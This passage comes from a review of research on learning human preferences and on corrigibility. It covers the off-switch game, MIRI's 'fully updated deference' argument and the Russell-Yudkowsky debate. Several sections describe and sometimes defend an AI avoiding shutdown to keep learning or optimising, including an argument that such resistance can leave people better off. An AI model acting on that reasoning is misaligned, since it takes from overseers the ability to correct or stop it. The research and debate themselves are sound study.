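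Anyone who knew Alice could probably work out what she wanted by watching her in other games, such as one where she had seen Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that such an observer already assumes a great deal about how people act on what they want.

### A few assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, normative. No amount of observation can establish them. Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair", because there are many options between assuming that people are noisily rational and assuming nothing about them. They hoped that a few normative assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest.

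*Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions writing down a specific model of people's mistakes as one direct way to begin. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a program that uses such a model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. It can infer a goal even from actions that fail, because it assumes that people plan for a while, act, and then plan again. That assumption fits someone who gets stuck halfway through a puzzle, but it would not explain Bob's behaviour, because his problem isn't that he stopped planning too soon.

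*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a few assumptions might help a robot learn much more about what people want. People could label some examples for the robot, such as a case where an irrelevant number affects a price and everyone agrees that this is a bias. The labels might then let it learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which describe human wants and errors at length. Without labels, the robot could treat this writing as more behaviour to predict, as a listener might treat a dishonest politician's speech.

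He also says the plan could fail if biases and preferences share so much machinery in the brain that a few examples can't separate them. The robot would then form categories that fit the labelled examples but were wrong elsewhere, and more intelligence wouldn't help because the categories themselves would be poorly defined. As an example of the overlap, he argues that the effect of an irrelevant number on a price is formally very close to an ordinary taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias. Language models can now explain most of the biases in a psychology textbook, which is some evidence that the plan could work. But textbooks cover cases that people have already classified, and the doubt is about the cases they haven't.

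In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin proposed using what people approve of as a second source of evidence, alongside what they do. Nora drinks coffee at nine, but she might approve if the robot offered to make it decaffeinated. The method assumes that the same preferences lie behind her actions and her approval but that her biases vary, so any difference between the two must come from bias. It can't detect a bias that affects both, and Martin expected that it would still need some labels.

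A robot that knew Nora's true reward function and knew that she acted against it would still pose a problem, because it could raise her reward by changing how she behaves, through advice, manipulation or force. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a robot should sometimes disobey an irrational person. In their formalism, a robot overrides her preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own actions lead to high regret. But the formalism has no neutral starting point, so failing to make her perfectly rational also counts as an override. They note that the formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

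### What people seem to know about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too. People infer one another's wants all the time and often agree about who is making a mistake, but by this argument they must share assumptions to do so, and they did not learn those assumptions from observation alone.

The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* suggests where the assumptions come from. It treats "she prefers sleep" as an interpretation people choose to place on behaviour, and proposes that evolution gave them a shared habit of interpreting it this way. A person models others using her own mind as a guide, which works well because their minds are like hers. A machine without this ability could predict people perfectly, conclude that they are fully rational, and not be wrong about any fact.

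On this view, designers could try to give the robot the human habit of interpreting behaviour. This assumes that the habit can be separated from the rest of the brain and that it deserves trust. Armstrong points out that separating it may run into the original problem again. As for trust, people readily agree that Alice is procrastinating, but they agree much less about whether someone who gives up a career to join a religious order is making a mistake.

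### Misreading a person's signals

These results may not apply to CIRL, because its robot treats human behaviour only as evidence about the reward. Everitt and his co-authors report that researchers disagreed about whether this protects CIRL from corrupted signals.

They tested the idea on a machine that allows for false reward signals and uses them only as evidence about the true reward. They regard CIRL as a possible way to build such machines. The machine can move freely between states and stay in any of them, most states are good, and at most two give false signals. Because it cannot find out which signals are false, in the worst case it still settles permanently in a state that looks excellent but is among the worst. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret per step approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1.

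A machine can do better if it learns about each state from several others. If at most two states produce false reports, reports from five states are enough, because at least three will be true and will agree. Everitt and colleagues proved that a machine can learn the true reward function this way, or by learning about each state from one known to be reliable. CIRL only partly meets this condition, because its robot sees what a person does in their current state, which mostly provides information about states a few steps away.

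Their example of how this can go wrong can be retold with a robotic wheelchair that moves between a study and a bedroom. It can drive to either room by itself or let its user steer. When she steers in the study, its sensor always reports that she is trying to stay, but about half the time they end up in the bedroom. Either she wants to stay and the sensor works, or she wants to leave and the sensor is broken. In both cases, her steering works only half the time. Her steering has no effect in the bedroom, so the wheelchair learns nothing there. It considers a working sensor more likely than a broken one, so it keeps her in the study for good. If the sensor is in fact broken, her regret is as large as it can be.

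Everitt and his co-authors concede that misleading a CIRL robot takes a more elaborate accident than misleading an ordinary reinforcement learner, so it may be less vulnerable. They recommend combining sources of evidence, including stories about human life and careful human evaluations of particular situations. But the majority vote works because a faulty sensor affects what the robot learns in one place and not in another. A person's biases stay with her wherever she is, so five reports may all contain the same mistake. Everitt and his co-authors suggest that human irrationality probably needs a different analysis.

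### Telling the robot

Nora could also try to teach the wheelchair what she wants, as the human does in a CIRL game. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because a complete policy already includes everything a person would say or demonstrate. If the wheelchair assumed that Nora taught the opposite of what she wants, it would draw the wrong conclusion from every lesson, and clearer lessons would make it more certain of those conclusions. To learn from her, it must assume that she knows what she wants, tries to convey it, and uses signals in the way it expects.

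These assumptions have one practical advantage over assumptions about how people choose, because designers can tell people what the robot expects and people can try to comply. People can't comply in the same way with a model of noisy rationality, since it describes mistakes they don't intend to make. If Nora presses the wrong button because she misread the instructions, better instructions may solve the problem. But they won't help if Bob is in denial about his health, because he would sincerely teach the robot to bring him cigarettes.

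## The dispute over whether uncertainty keeps a machine correctable (2017–2022)

A robot that believed Bob's sincere lessons would keep bringing him cigarettes, and his family might eventually want to switch it off. In the off-switch game, an uncertain robot lets people switch it off because their decision is its only source of information about what they want. Researchers at MIRI argued that a machine with other sources would prevent the shutdown, learn all it could about people's wishes, and then act on what it had learned without deferring to anyone. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. If they are right, a machine may resist correction even while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn more later.

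### Five options and a sixth

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with an AI that assigns a probability of one third to each of three reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI believes people's behaviour depends on which function is correct. If it is U₂, for example, people left to themselves will pursue something that scores fairly well under U₂.

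The AI comes to favour U₁ and starts to act on it, and its programmers walk towards the shutdown button. The AI concludes that U₁ must be wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of one half each. It has five options:

1. carry on optimising U₁;
2. switch to optimising U₂;
3. switch to optimising U₃;
4. optimise the average of U₂ and U₃;
5. shut down and let people pursue whatever they do in fact pursue.

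Let u be the outcome of option 4, and let v₂ and v₃ be the outcomes people would reach by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were correct. The AI prefers to shut down if

½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Suppose an AI doesn't know which of two functions is correct. It would score 100 by optimizing the correct one and 0 by optimizing the wrong one, while an even mixture would score 50 under either. People are less capable and would score only 60. The AI still shuts down, because people would pursue the correct function, while it would have to guess or compromise.

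The AI's reason to shut down grows with the number of objectives it considers possible. If a hundred objectives were equally likely, and an even mixture of what they value scored 1 under each, the AI would shut down as long as it expected people to do better than 1. But if the only possible objectives were making paperclips and making staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score higher than anything people would plausibly do, so the AI would keep running.

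The difficulty comes from a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers evidence until it has learned as much as it can, and then optimises. If learning reduces its payoff by 5 units, the options compare as follows.

| Option | If U₂ is correct | If U₃ is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
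| Optimise the average | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then optimise | 95 | 95 | 95 |

People's only advantage was that they knew the target, and the AI can learn it by watching them. Even before it has learned anything, the AI can predict that it will do better by staying on, whichever reward function it eventually settles on. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be no more corrigible than one with a fixed reward function T, where T is the function it would believe to be correct after seeing all the evidence. Such an AI would also resist changes to its learning rule, since a new rule might lead it to a function other than T.

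The table may undervalue shutting down. People who switch off an AI will probably build a better one, or repair the old one and restart it, so shutdown might be worth 98 instead of 60. The AI would then accept shutdown, but only if it expected the repaired version to score higher by the correct function. It could expect this if people repaired its hardware or planning, but it has no such reason to accept a different learning rule, because it already expects its own to find the correct function.

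### Why permanent doubt doesn't help

Making the AI permanently uncertain about whether U₂ or U₃ is correct would not solve this problem. Suppose its designers make it believe that it can never find out. It will accept shutdown only if it also believes that people would act differently depending on which is correct. But if people do act differently, it can find out which is correct by watching them.

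The designers could instead make the AI believe that people would do the same thing in both cases, so that it would learn nothing by watching them. But shutdown would then be attractive only if that action scored well under both functions, say 60. This means an outcome that is good under both is possible, and a more capable AI can probably find a better one.

Uncertainty unrelated to human behaviour could last forever, but it would give the AI no reason to defer, since the AI could learn nothing from people's decisions. Once the AI concluded that no further evidence was available, it would maximise the probability-weighted average of the remaining reward functions, which is itself a fixed reward function. A CIRL robot working alone does the same when it acts on the mean of its posterior.

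Russell accepts this mathematics. In his 2022 essay, he writes that unresolvable uncertainty "can be integrated out of any decision problem", which leaves a definite average objective. He adds that this step is invalid while the machine can still acquire evidence about the true objective. Both sides therefore agree that uncertainty about the objective matters only while the machine can learn more about it.

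When programmers reach for the shutdown button, they believe the AI's reasoning will lead it to the wrong answer even after it has taken their alarm into account. A corrigible AI would have to believe this about itself. Ordinary decision-makers don't, because they update on new evidence and then trust the result. An Arbital article compares the belief to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be wrong. Some non-standard decision theories can represent his situation, and the article suggests them as a line of research but doesn't offer a design.

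### Russell's two answers

In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring to Harriet as it learns more about her, and answers "yes and yes". The first yes is benign, because if Robbie's prior includes Harriet's true preferences, it can learn them, and she then never has a reason to switch it off. The second yes applies when the prior excludes her true preferences, as it did when Robbie became certain of the wrong value for paperclips.

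An endnote explains how that happens. Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents and a staple at 88. Robbie knows that the two values add up to a dollar, but assumes that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to her. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses because the paperclips are worth only 48 cents to her and the staple is worth 88. Under every value Robbie considers possible, her refusal is a mistake. It would cost her 25 cents if a paperclip were worth 25 cents, and 50 cents if a paperclip were worth 30. Robbie assumes that people make large mistakes less often than small ones, so each time Harriet tries to correct it by refusing, it becomes more confident that she values a paperclip at about 25 cents, which is wrong.

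Russell and MIRI therefore agree that deference ends, but they disagree about which of Russell's two answers would apply to a real machine. His case for the benign answer rests on his 2017 proposal, which the book restates as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

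He means these as a guide for researchers, not as laws for the machine to obey. He uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. If Nora could watch two detailed enough films of lives she might lead, she could say which she preferred or that she had no preference. The machine attaches no value to its own existence, though it may protect itself to stay useful.

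The third principle is meant to connect the machine to the person. Russell argues that it is probably meaningless to say a preference exists if it could never affect any choice, actual or hypothetical. He also expects abundant evidence of people's preferences, including books, films and even the way they arrange their houses. For example, people put vases in the middle of tables because they don't want them to fall. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a preference can affect choices without an observer being able to work out what it is.

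### What a guarantee would have to promise

Russell's account of what he had proved changed over these years. Russell (2017) called the benefit to the human only a "desired theorem". In slides for a later talk, Russell (2019) listed "robot is provably beneficial" as a theorem about the off-switch model, where it holds if Harriet is rational and Robbie waits for her. He was more cautious in *Human Compatible*, published later the same year, which is about machines in general and where he calls "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise".

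He hopes for a theorem about a machine built from certain components, connected in a certain way, with certain learning algorithms. It would show that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very nearly as valuable to humans as the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. This would have to hold however intelligent the components became.

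Such a theorem would be about the actual outcomes for people, rather than the robot's expectations, which are the subject of the off-switch theorem. Russell settles for "very high probability" because evidence can mislead any machine that learns. If a roulette ball lands on zero forty times in a row, a machine may reasonably decide that someone has rigged the table, though the streak could have happened by chance. He says researchers are a long way from proving any such theorem about really intelligent machines in the real world.

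He also warns that a proof from false assumptions describes an imaginary world. Structural engineers deliberately make a false assumption when they treat a steel beam as perfectly rigid. They can trust the result if the forces they calculate would bend a real beam only slightly. But when a beam is under compression, even a slight bend can increase the forces, which bend it further until it fails, so they have to repeat the analysis with a flexible beam.

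Russell compares the rational human assumed in his theorems to the rigid beam, and thinks this assumption is "probably much worse". His results still hold if people's behaviour is somewhat random, but he finds it far from clear what happens given the complexities of real people. Robbie's paperclip error behaves like the compressed beam, because the more Harriet pushes back, the further Robbie's belief moves in the wrong direction.

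If a safety proof fails, he advises designers to improve the machine instead of strengthening the assumptions. For example, they should make sure that a machine has no incentive to change critical parts of its code, rather than simply assume that the code will stay the same. He exempts a few assumptions on the grounds that "otherwise we might as well go home". His examples are that the universe follows fairly constant laws, and that people care about the future in a roughly coherent and stable way.

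His examples don't include a prior that contains the truth, so by his own advice, designers should look for a machine that remains safe without one. MIRI also wants such a machine, but argues that uncertainty about the reward function can't provide that safety.

Russell concedes a great deal about human irrationality. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and a machine that assumed he was rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. To avoid such conclusions, Russell suggests studying the main ways people depart from rationality and learning their preferences from behaviour that shows those departures.

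In his 2022 essay, Russell adds that preferences change. A machine must decide whether to serve Harriet as she is in 2022 or as she will be in 2035, and it might gradually shape her preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He also states the central result, that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to humans, given certain assumptions about which rewards the prior includes and how biased the prior is. He credits this result to the 2016 paper on CIRL, but it is not one of the three theorems in the body of that paper.

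### Russell and Yudkowsky

The two sides answered each other directly in Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Alexander explains MIRI's argument with the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but doesn't know what that colour is. People ask it to shut down, saying they would be sure to get the colour right. The AI asks them what the colour is, and when they answer "red", it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

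Alexander published replies from Russell and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Russell applied the off-switch theorem to the sixth option, treating doing nothing and continuing to observe as the AI's proposed action. If the AI isn't sure that people would allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, he argued that it should announce the plan and let them switch it off. He saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

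Whether this works depends on what the AI already believes. In the table above, staying on beats shutting down by 35 units whichever function is correct, so no answer from people could change the AI's decision. Robbie was in the same position when it was sure that Harriet would like the hotel. Russell's reply requires an AI that assigns some real probability to staying on being worse than shutting down. A machine with a broad prior might well do so at first.

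Yudkowsky replied that the AI can stop deferring before it is certain. He argued that it stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, and that it can foresee this point and will defend itself beforehand in order to get there.

They also disagreed about the prior. Russell said that the paperclip story required a prior in which people want the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours and every other wish has probability zero. With that prior, he said, the story only restated the point that an AI with a fixed, known objective won't want people to switch it off. He added that a prior might exclude people's true utility function but include one so similar that maximising it would give them 99.9 per cent of the possible utility. People would then probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

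Alexander had written that the argument applies even if the AI's function differs from the true one by only 0.1 per cent. Russell's 0.1 per cent is instead a loss in what people receive, which is small by definition. A slight difference between functions can still be disastrous when a powerful machine optimises the wrong one.

In an example from *Human Compatible*, Robbie has a long list of Harriet's possible concerns about the climate, but the list omits the colour of the sky. Robbie will turn the sky orange if that lets it do slightly better on sea level and rainfall. Russell's reassurance therefore applies only if designers can show that the loss is small, and a nearly complete list of concerns doesn't show that.

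Yudkowsky went much further, arguing that an AI that learned by any rule people now know how to state would end up with an estimate of human values so wrong that maximising it would destroy everything people value. Neither he nor Russell proposed a specific prior and worked out where it would lead, so the exchange didn't settle which of them was right about real machines.

Russell also rejected the complaint that learning preferences only replaces the problem of writing down what people want with the problem of writing down a rule for finding out. He argued that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences it would learn, but pointed out that an AI with the wrong rule is no easier to shut down. The analogy is also limited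 because anyone with a computer can check a square root by squaring it, while nobody has a comparable check for an inferred preference.

Yudkowsky and Russell also debated whether anyone could build such an AI. Yudkowsky had written that nobody knows how to tell an AI to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. Russell replied that some powerful systems do have explicit goals. His example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines learning with old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky agreed for environments that programmers fully understand. In other environments, he said, designers can reward an AI for what appears on a webcam, but they don't know how to direct it towards the paperclips themselves.

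Alexander declined to judge between Yudkowsky and Russell. He thought their disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. If it could, he thought everything Yudkowsky wrote made sense; otherwise, everything Russell wrote did.

### Can the prior be set aside?

The researcher Ivan Vendrov had reached a similar diagnosis. Almost none of the alignment researchers he knew thought that uncertainty about the reward function was a promising approach, and they most often cited fully updated deference as the reason. In 2022 he argued that this was a poor reason. In the three-function example, the function V that describes what people truly want is not one of the three, and the AI gives it a probability of zero. Any advocate of the approach would agree that the true function needs a positive probability. Vendrov therefore treated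 the faulty prior as a separate problem and asked how much of the argument still held if V was one of the three.

The AI still refuses to shut down, because it expects to achieve more than people would. If it is right, shutting down would be bad for people by their own standards. If it is mistaken, the problem should shrink as AI improves, since more capable AIs make fewer mistakes.

Vendrov allowed for two exceptions. The AI might have a bug in its code, but that is a danger for almost any approach. More seriously, developers under competitive pressure might select AIs for effective action more than for accurate beliefs. He claimed only that this argument against the approach was weak, not that the approach would succeed.

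Making an AI more capable removes only the mistakes it can recognise. If its rule for learning what people want is wrong, the AI can reason perfectly and predict people accurately without ever discovering the error, because the rule also determines what the AI counts as evidence about their wishes.

Vendrov thought it was easy to describe a prior broad enough to include the truth, even if no computer could use it. The prior would cover every possible program that computes a reward function. But it would cover only reward functions, and the AI also needs a model of humans.

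Christiano agreed that the problem was the prior, but not that researchers could set it aside. He argued that an AI's uncertainty no longer makes it corrigible once it has updated on all the evidence. Its designers therefore still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data, and many researchers expect finding one to be very difficult. These researchers had been interested in corrigibility because it might provide an "out", a way to stay safe without solving that problem. They are mostly resigned to a wrong prior, or to behaviour that can't reveal people's values, so an argument that assumes those problems away doesn't help them.

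Vendrov replied that any remaining disagreement was perhaps only about how to explain the difficulty. He preferred to point people to the problem of inferring goals from behaviour, because corrigibility doesn't fit neatly into the CIRL framework. He also agreed with Christiano's suggestion that CIRL is better understood as a precise statement of the problem than as a solution to it.

### When resisting shutdown does no harm

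Suppose the AI's prior gives the true reward function a positive probability, its human model is correct, and people's behaviour contains enough evidence to tell the true function from the others. In the example with three functions, the AI avoids shutdown, learns which function is correct, and achieves a reward of 95, where people would have achieved 60. It disobeys people but leaves them better off by their own reward function. Even a prior that favours a wrong function does little lasting damage here, unless the AI does something irreversible before the evidence corrects the prior.

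People might want to be able to stop the machine however well it serves them, and that is a preference too. In another endnote to *Human Compatible*, Russell observes that a person may prefer to manage without a machine's help even if the result is worse, and that the machine should then normally not help. An AI that knew Nora's true reward function would know how much she valued the switch, and would let her use it if she valued it more than the 35 units she would gain from keeping the AI running.

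In this case, MIRI's argument shows that the AI is incorrigible but not that it does harm. That conclusion requires a further premise, stated in the Arbital article, that for any prior people currently know how to write down, the AI's final function T is likely to be very far from what they really want. That premise fails here. The article acknowledges that if T could reliably match human values, people could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as possible.

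A robot with a wrong model of humans can be misled even if it gives the true θ a positive prior probability. The robots misled by the empty tea tin and by Carey's sign error both started by giving the true θ a probability of one half, so Russell's advice never to rule out a possible preference would not have prevented either mistake. If an AI also did not rule out any possible human model, it could not determine what people want from any amount of behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows.

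The value of a switch that the AI cannot block depends on how likely this kind of failure is. Suppose people think there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI will settle on a wrong function, and that they would lose 10,000 units if it acted on that function. If the AI resists shutdown, they can expect 0.99 × 95 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −6. If they have a working switch and use it only when the AI is wrong, they can expect 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 60, or about 95. The switch is therefore worth about 100 units to them, but nothing by the AI's calculation, because the AI assigns zero probability to the failure the switch guards against. These figures assume that people can tell when the AI has gone wrong.

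One reply is that it is unreasonable to demand that an AI defer forever, since no rational agent would, but that a good reasoner would still notice when it had missed something. If the AI thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that people would want to shut it down, and they plainly did, it should suspect that the truth was not among its hypotheses and look for new ones. Russell similarly suggests in his book that if Robbie can't explain Harriet's decisions by anything it knows about, it can infer that she cares about something else and try to work out what.

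This would help with errors that cause surprising behaviour. A shutdown attempt might surprise the AI enough, provided the AI didn't prevent it first or dismiss it as a human mistake. It would not help Nora, because her robot sees the coffee it expects every morning.

Christiano thought it very unlikely that an AI would kill everyone because it was unsure what people wanted, since it is fairly obvious that people don't want to die. He also thought it plausible that an AI could learn to be corrigible from a narrower kind of training, in which case fully updated deference would not be a big problem. But he wasn't convinced that the AI's uncertainty about rewards would be the main reason it was corrigible.

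He also said that, as he understood from a conversation with Russell, Russell accepts that inferring people's goals may be hard "in the limit", when machines become extremely capable. But Russell thinks cognitive science may be able to keep up with AI, so that people always have a model of themselves good enough for the machines of the day. Christiano found this mostly plausible if the approach only had to work briefly, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. Vendrov also saw value in a stopgap, because it would let people safely use more capable AI and give other research more time. Such a stopgap can tolerate some error in the human model, as long as small errors cause only small losses.

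## How much harm a wrong human model does (2018–2025)

Researchers have used theorems and experiments with simulated and real people to study whether a slightly wrong human model does only slight harm. The theorems show that a tiny error in the model can leave a robot badly wrong about what someone wants. In the experiments, however, a roughly correct model was usually good enough.

### Errors that a model can absorb

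Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a human model still let a robot infer the right reward function. They assume the robot has watched a person long enough to know her whole policy. The robot uses a human model f, but she acts according to a different model g. The robot looks for a reward function that would produce her policy if f were correct. The model f is robust to the error if every reward function the robot could find this way is equivalent to her true one. It must also lead to the right answer when there is no error, and be able to produce every policy that g can.

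Two reward functions can be equivalent in the weaker sense that they have the same best policies, or in the stricter sense that they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose Nora likes coffee best, then tea, then cocoa, but her cocoa tin looks like her coffee tin. She makes coffee on 70 per cent of mornings, cocoa on 20 and tea on 10. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational correctly infers that coffee is her favourite, but wrongly infers that she prefers cocoa to tea. This mistake does her no harm while there is coffee, but once it runs out, the robot would choose cocoa for her instead of tea.

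Skalse and Abate derived which errors three common models of human behaviour can tolerate. In the maximum-entropy model, a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for the randomness of her choices.

| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
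| Maximum-entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

None of the three tolerates a wrong discount rate, which sets how much a person values later rewards, or a wrong transition model, which describes the results of her actions. But these theorems require exact equivalence, so an almost perfect inference counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate presumed that if the discount rate and transition model were nearly right, the robot's ranking of policies would be close to the true one.

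### A discount rate that is off by 0.01

A year later, Skalse and Abate found that it need not be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaced the test of whether two reward functions are equivalent with a measure of the distance between them. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart.

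The distance calculation removes any differences that don't affect the ranking, scales both reward functions to the same size, and halves the straight-line distance between them. If a robot optimises the wrong reward function, a person's largest possible loss, as a share of the gap between her best and worst policies, is at most a constant times this distance. It is also at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that some policy change would serve her badly.

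A human model is ε-robust to an error if the reward function the robot infers is never more than ε from the true one. The noisily rational model meets this standard only if the person acts exactly as the model would predict for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. It tolerates an error of any size in the noise level, because the robot already has her whole policy. But if the discount rate or the transition model is even slightly wrong, no ε below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and in the worst case the inferred reward function is about as far from the true one as a randomly chosen one would be.

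Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a person who can go straight to a destination or take a detour. Suppose Nora can go straight to bed, which is worth 0, or have a coffee first. The coffee brings one reward now, and the night after it brings another one step later. The robot assumes that she values the later reward at 0.91 of its full value, but she values it at 0.90. From how often she makes coffee, the robot infers that the detour is worth 1 unit in total. It can't tell how that total divides between the coffee and the night, so all three of these reward functions fit.

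| Coffee | Night | Total at 0.91 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 911 | −1,000 | 1 | 11 |
| −909 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

If 0.91 were correct, the robot could choose any row, since coffee is 1 unit better than going straight to bed in each of them. At Nora's real rate, the bottom row implies that she would be better off without the coffee, when she would actually be better off with it. A smaller error in the rate would have the same effect if the payoffs were larger.

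An error in the transition model has a similar effect. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right may land directly to the right, or diagonally up or down from there, with equal probability. One reward function gives her 1 for each of these landings. Another gives her −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1 for stepping right, so a robot that models the floor as slippery cannot tell them apart. If the floor is actually dry and she always lands where she aims, the first reward function means she wants to go right, and the second means she wants to avoid it.

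Skalse and Abate also proved that the usual noisy models are not robust to small, arbitrary changes in behaviour. Suppose Nora values her favourite drink only 0.02 units more than the other. She makes coffee on 50.5 per cent of mornings if she prefers coffee and on 49.5 per cent if she prefers tea, so a change of one percentage point can reverse the robot's conclusion. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't remove the problem, because large payoffs can also cancel out and leave someone almost indifferent.

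In this example the distance is 1, the largest possible, yet Nora loses only 0.02 units a morning from the robot's mistake. The distance measures her loss relative to the gap between her best and worst policies, and here that gap is tiny. A large distance therefore shows that the robot has misunderstood her, but not that she will lose much.

### Conditions that keep the error small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had asked the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) and reached a more hopeful answer. They too began with a bad case, in which a person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether she prefers high or low settings. The robot sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the setting the robot happened to see. The interval is so narrow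 that she would almost never choose from it, so the robot's model describes her behaviour almost perfectly.

Hong and colleagues proved that such a person can exist for any human model and any set of observations, as long as the actions are continuous. The squared error in θ is then more than half its largest possible value. But her quirk has to match the exact actions in the robot's data, which they think is unlikely in practice.

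Their main theorem gives a condition that rules out such quirks. Both the robot's model and the person's real behaviour must be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become more attractive again as θ rises further. The average squared error in the robot's estimate is then at most

2D / c

where D measures how far the robot's predictions differ from her actual choices, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant c is larger when her behaviour singles out one value of θ more sharply. In Nora's kitchen, for example, suppose her favourite drink is worth 2 units more than the other, but she makes it on 85 per cent of mornings instead of the expected 88. The robot estimates the difference at 1.73 units.

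The condition can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move only if θ is below 4 or above 6. The bound can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues derived a limit on D for a person whose discount rate differs from the one the robot assumes. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed rate of 0.98 and a true rate of 0.97, the limit is 500, which is too high to guarantee anything useful.

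In the experiments, the error grew much more gradually. In one, simulated people crossed a grid with lava traps, where 30 per cent of moves went astray. They could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue to a goal worth 3, and the robot had to infer the value of the goal. Some people underestimated how often moves went astray, and others cared too little about the future, but the robot assumed that they were all noisily rational. Its error was small when the bias was small and increased as the bias increased.

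Another experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers gave the robot a series of human models, from a near-perfect pilot to an exact copy of the imitation program. The robot's estimate improved as the model became more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a huge one in the estimate.

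Skalse and Abate object that this work measures the wrong thing. If the robot estimates the difference between Nora's drinks at −0.02 instead of 0.02, its estimate is off by only 0.04, but it ranks the drinks in the wrong order. They also object that the theorem assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it leaves open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that someone who relied on the bound when its conditions failed could get a catastrophically wrong estimate without knowing it.

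### Mistakes that carry information

Human mistakes can even help a robot infer what a person wants, if it models them correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they couldn't have checked the robot's answer. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, all but one of the biases could make a person's reward function easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

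The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her reward function was, so the robot learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Her behaviour raised the probability the robot typically assigned to the true reward function from 25 per cent, equivalent to guessing, to about 50 per cent.

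Random errors can be informative too. If Nora always makes her favourite drink, the robot learns which drink she prefers but not how strongly. If she makes it on 88 per cent of mornings, a robot that knows how her errors arise can work out that she values it 2 units more than the alternative.

These benefits depend on the robot having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the robot make the usual assumption that people are noisily rational, but paired it with a biased person, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, the person went to a nearby reward because she didn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one, and the robot concluded that the larger reward could not be worth much more to her.

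The robot often did much better if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It learned more than a robot that assumed noisy rationality even when it was wrong about the form of short-sightedness, for example by assuming that a person valued later rewards less when she actually ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps.

### Learning the biases from data

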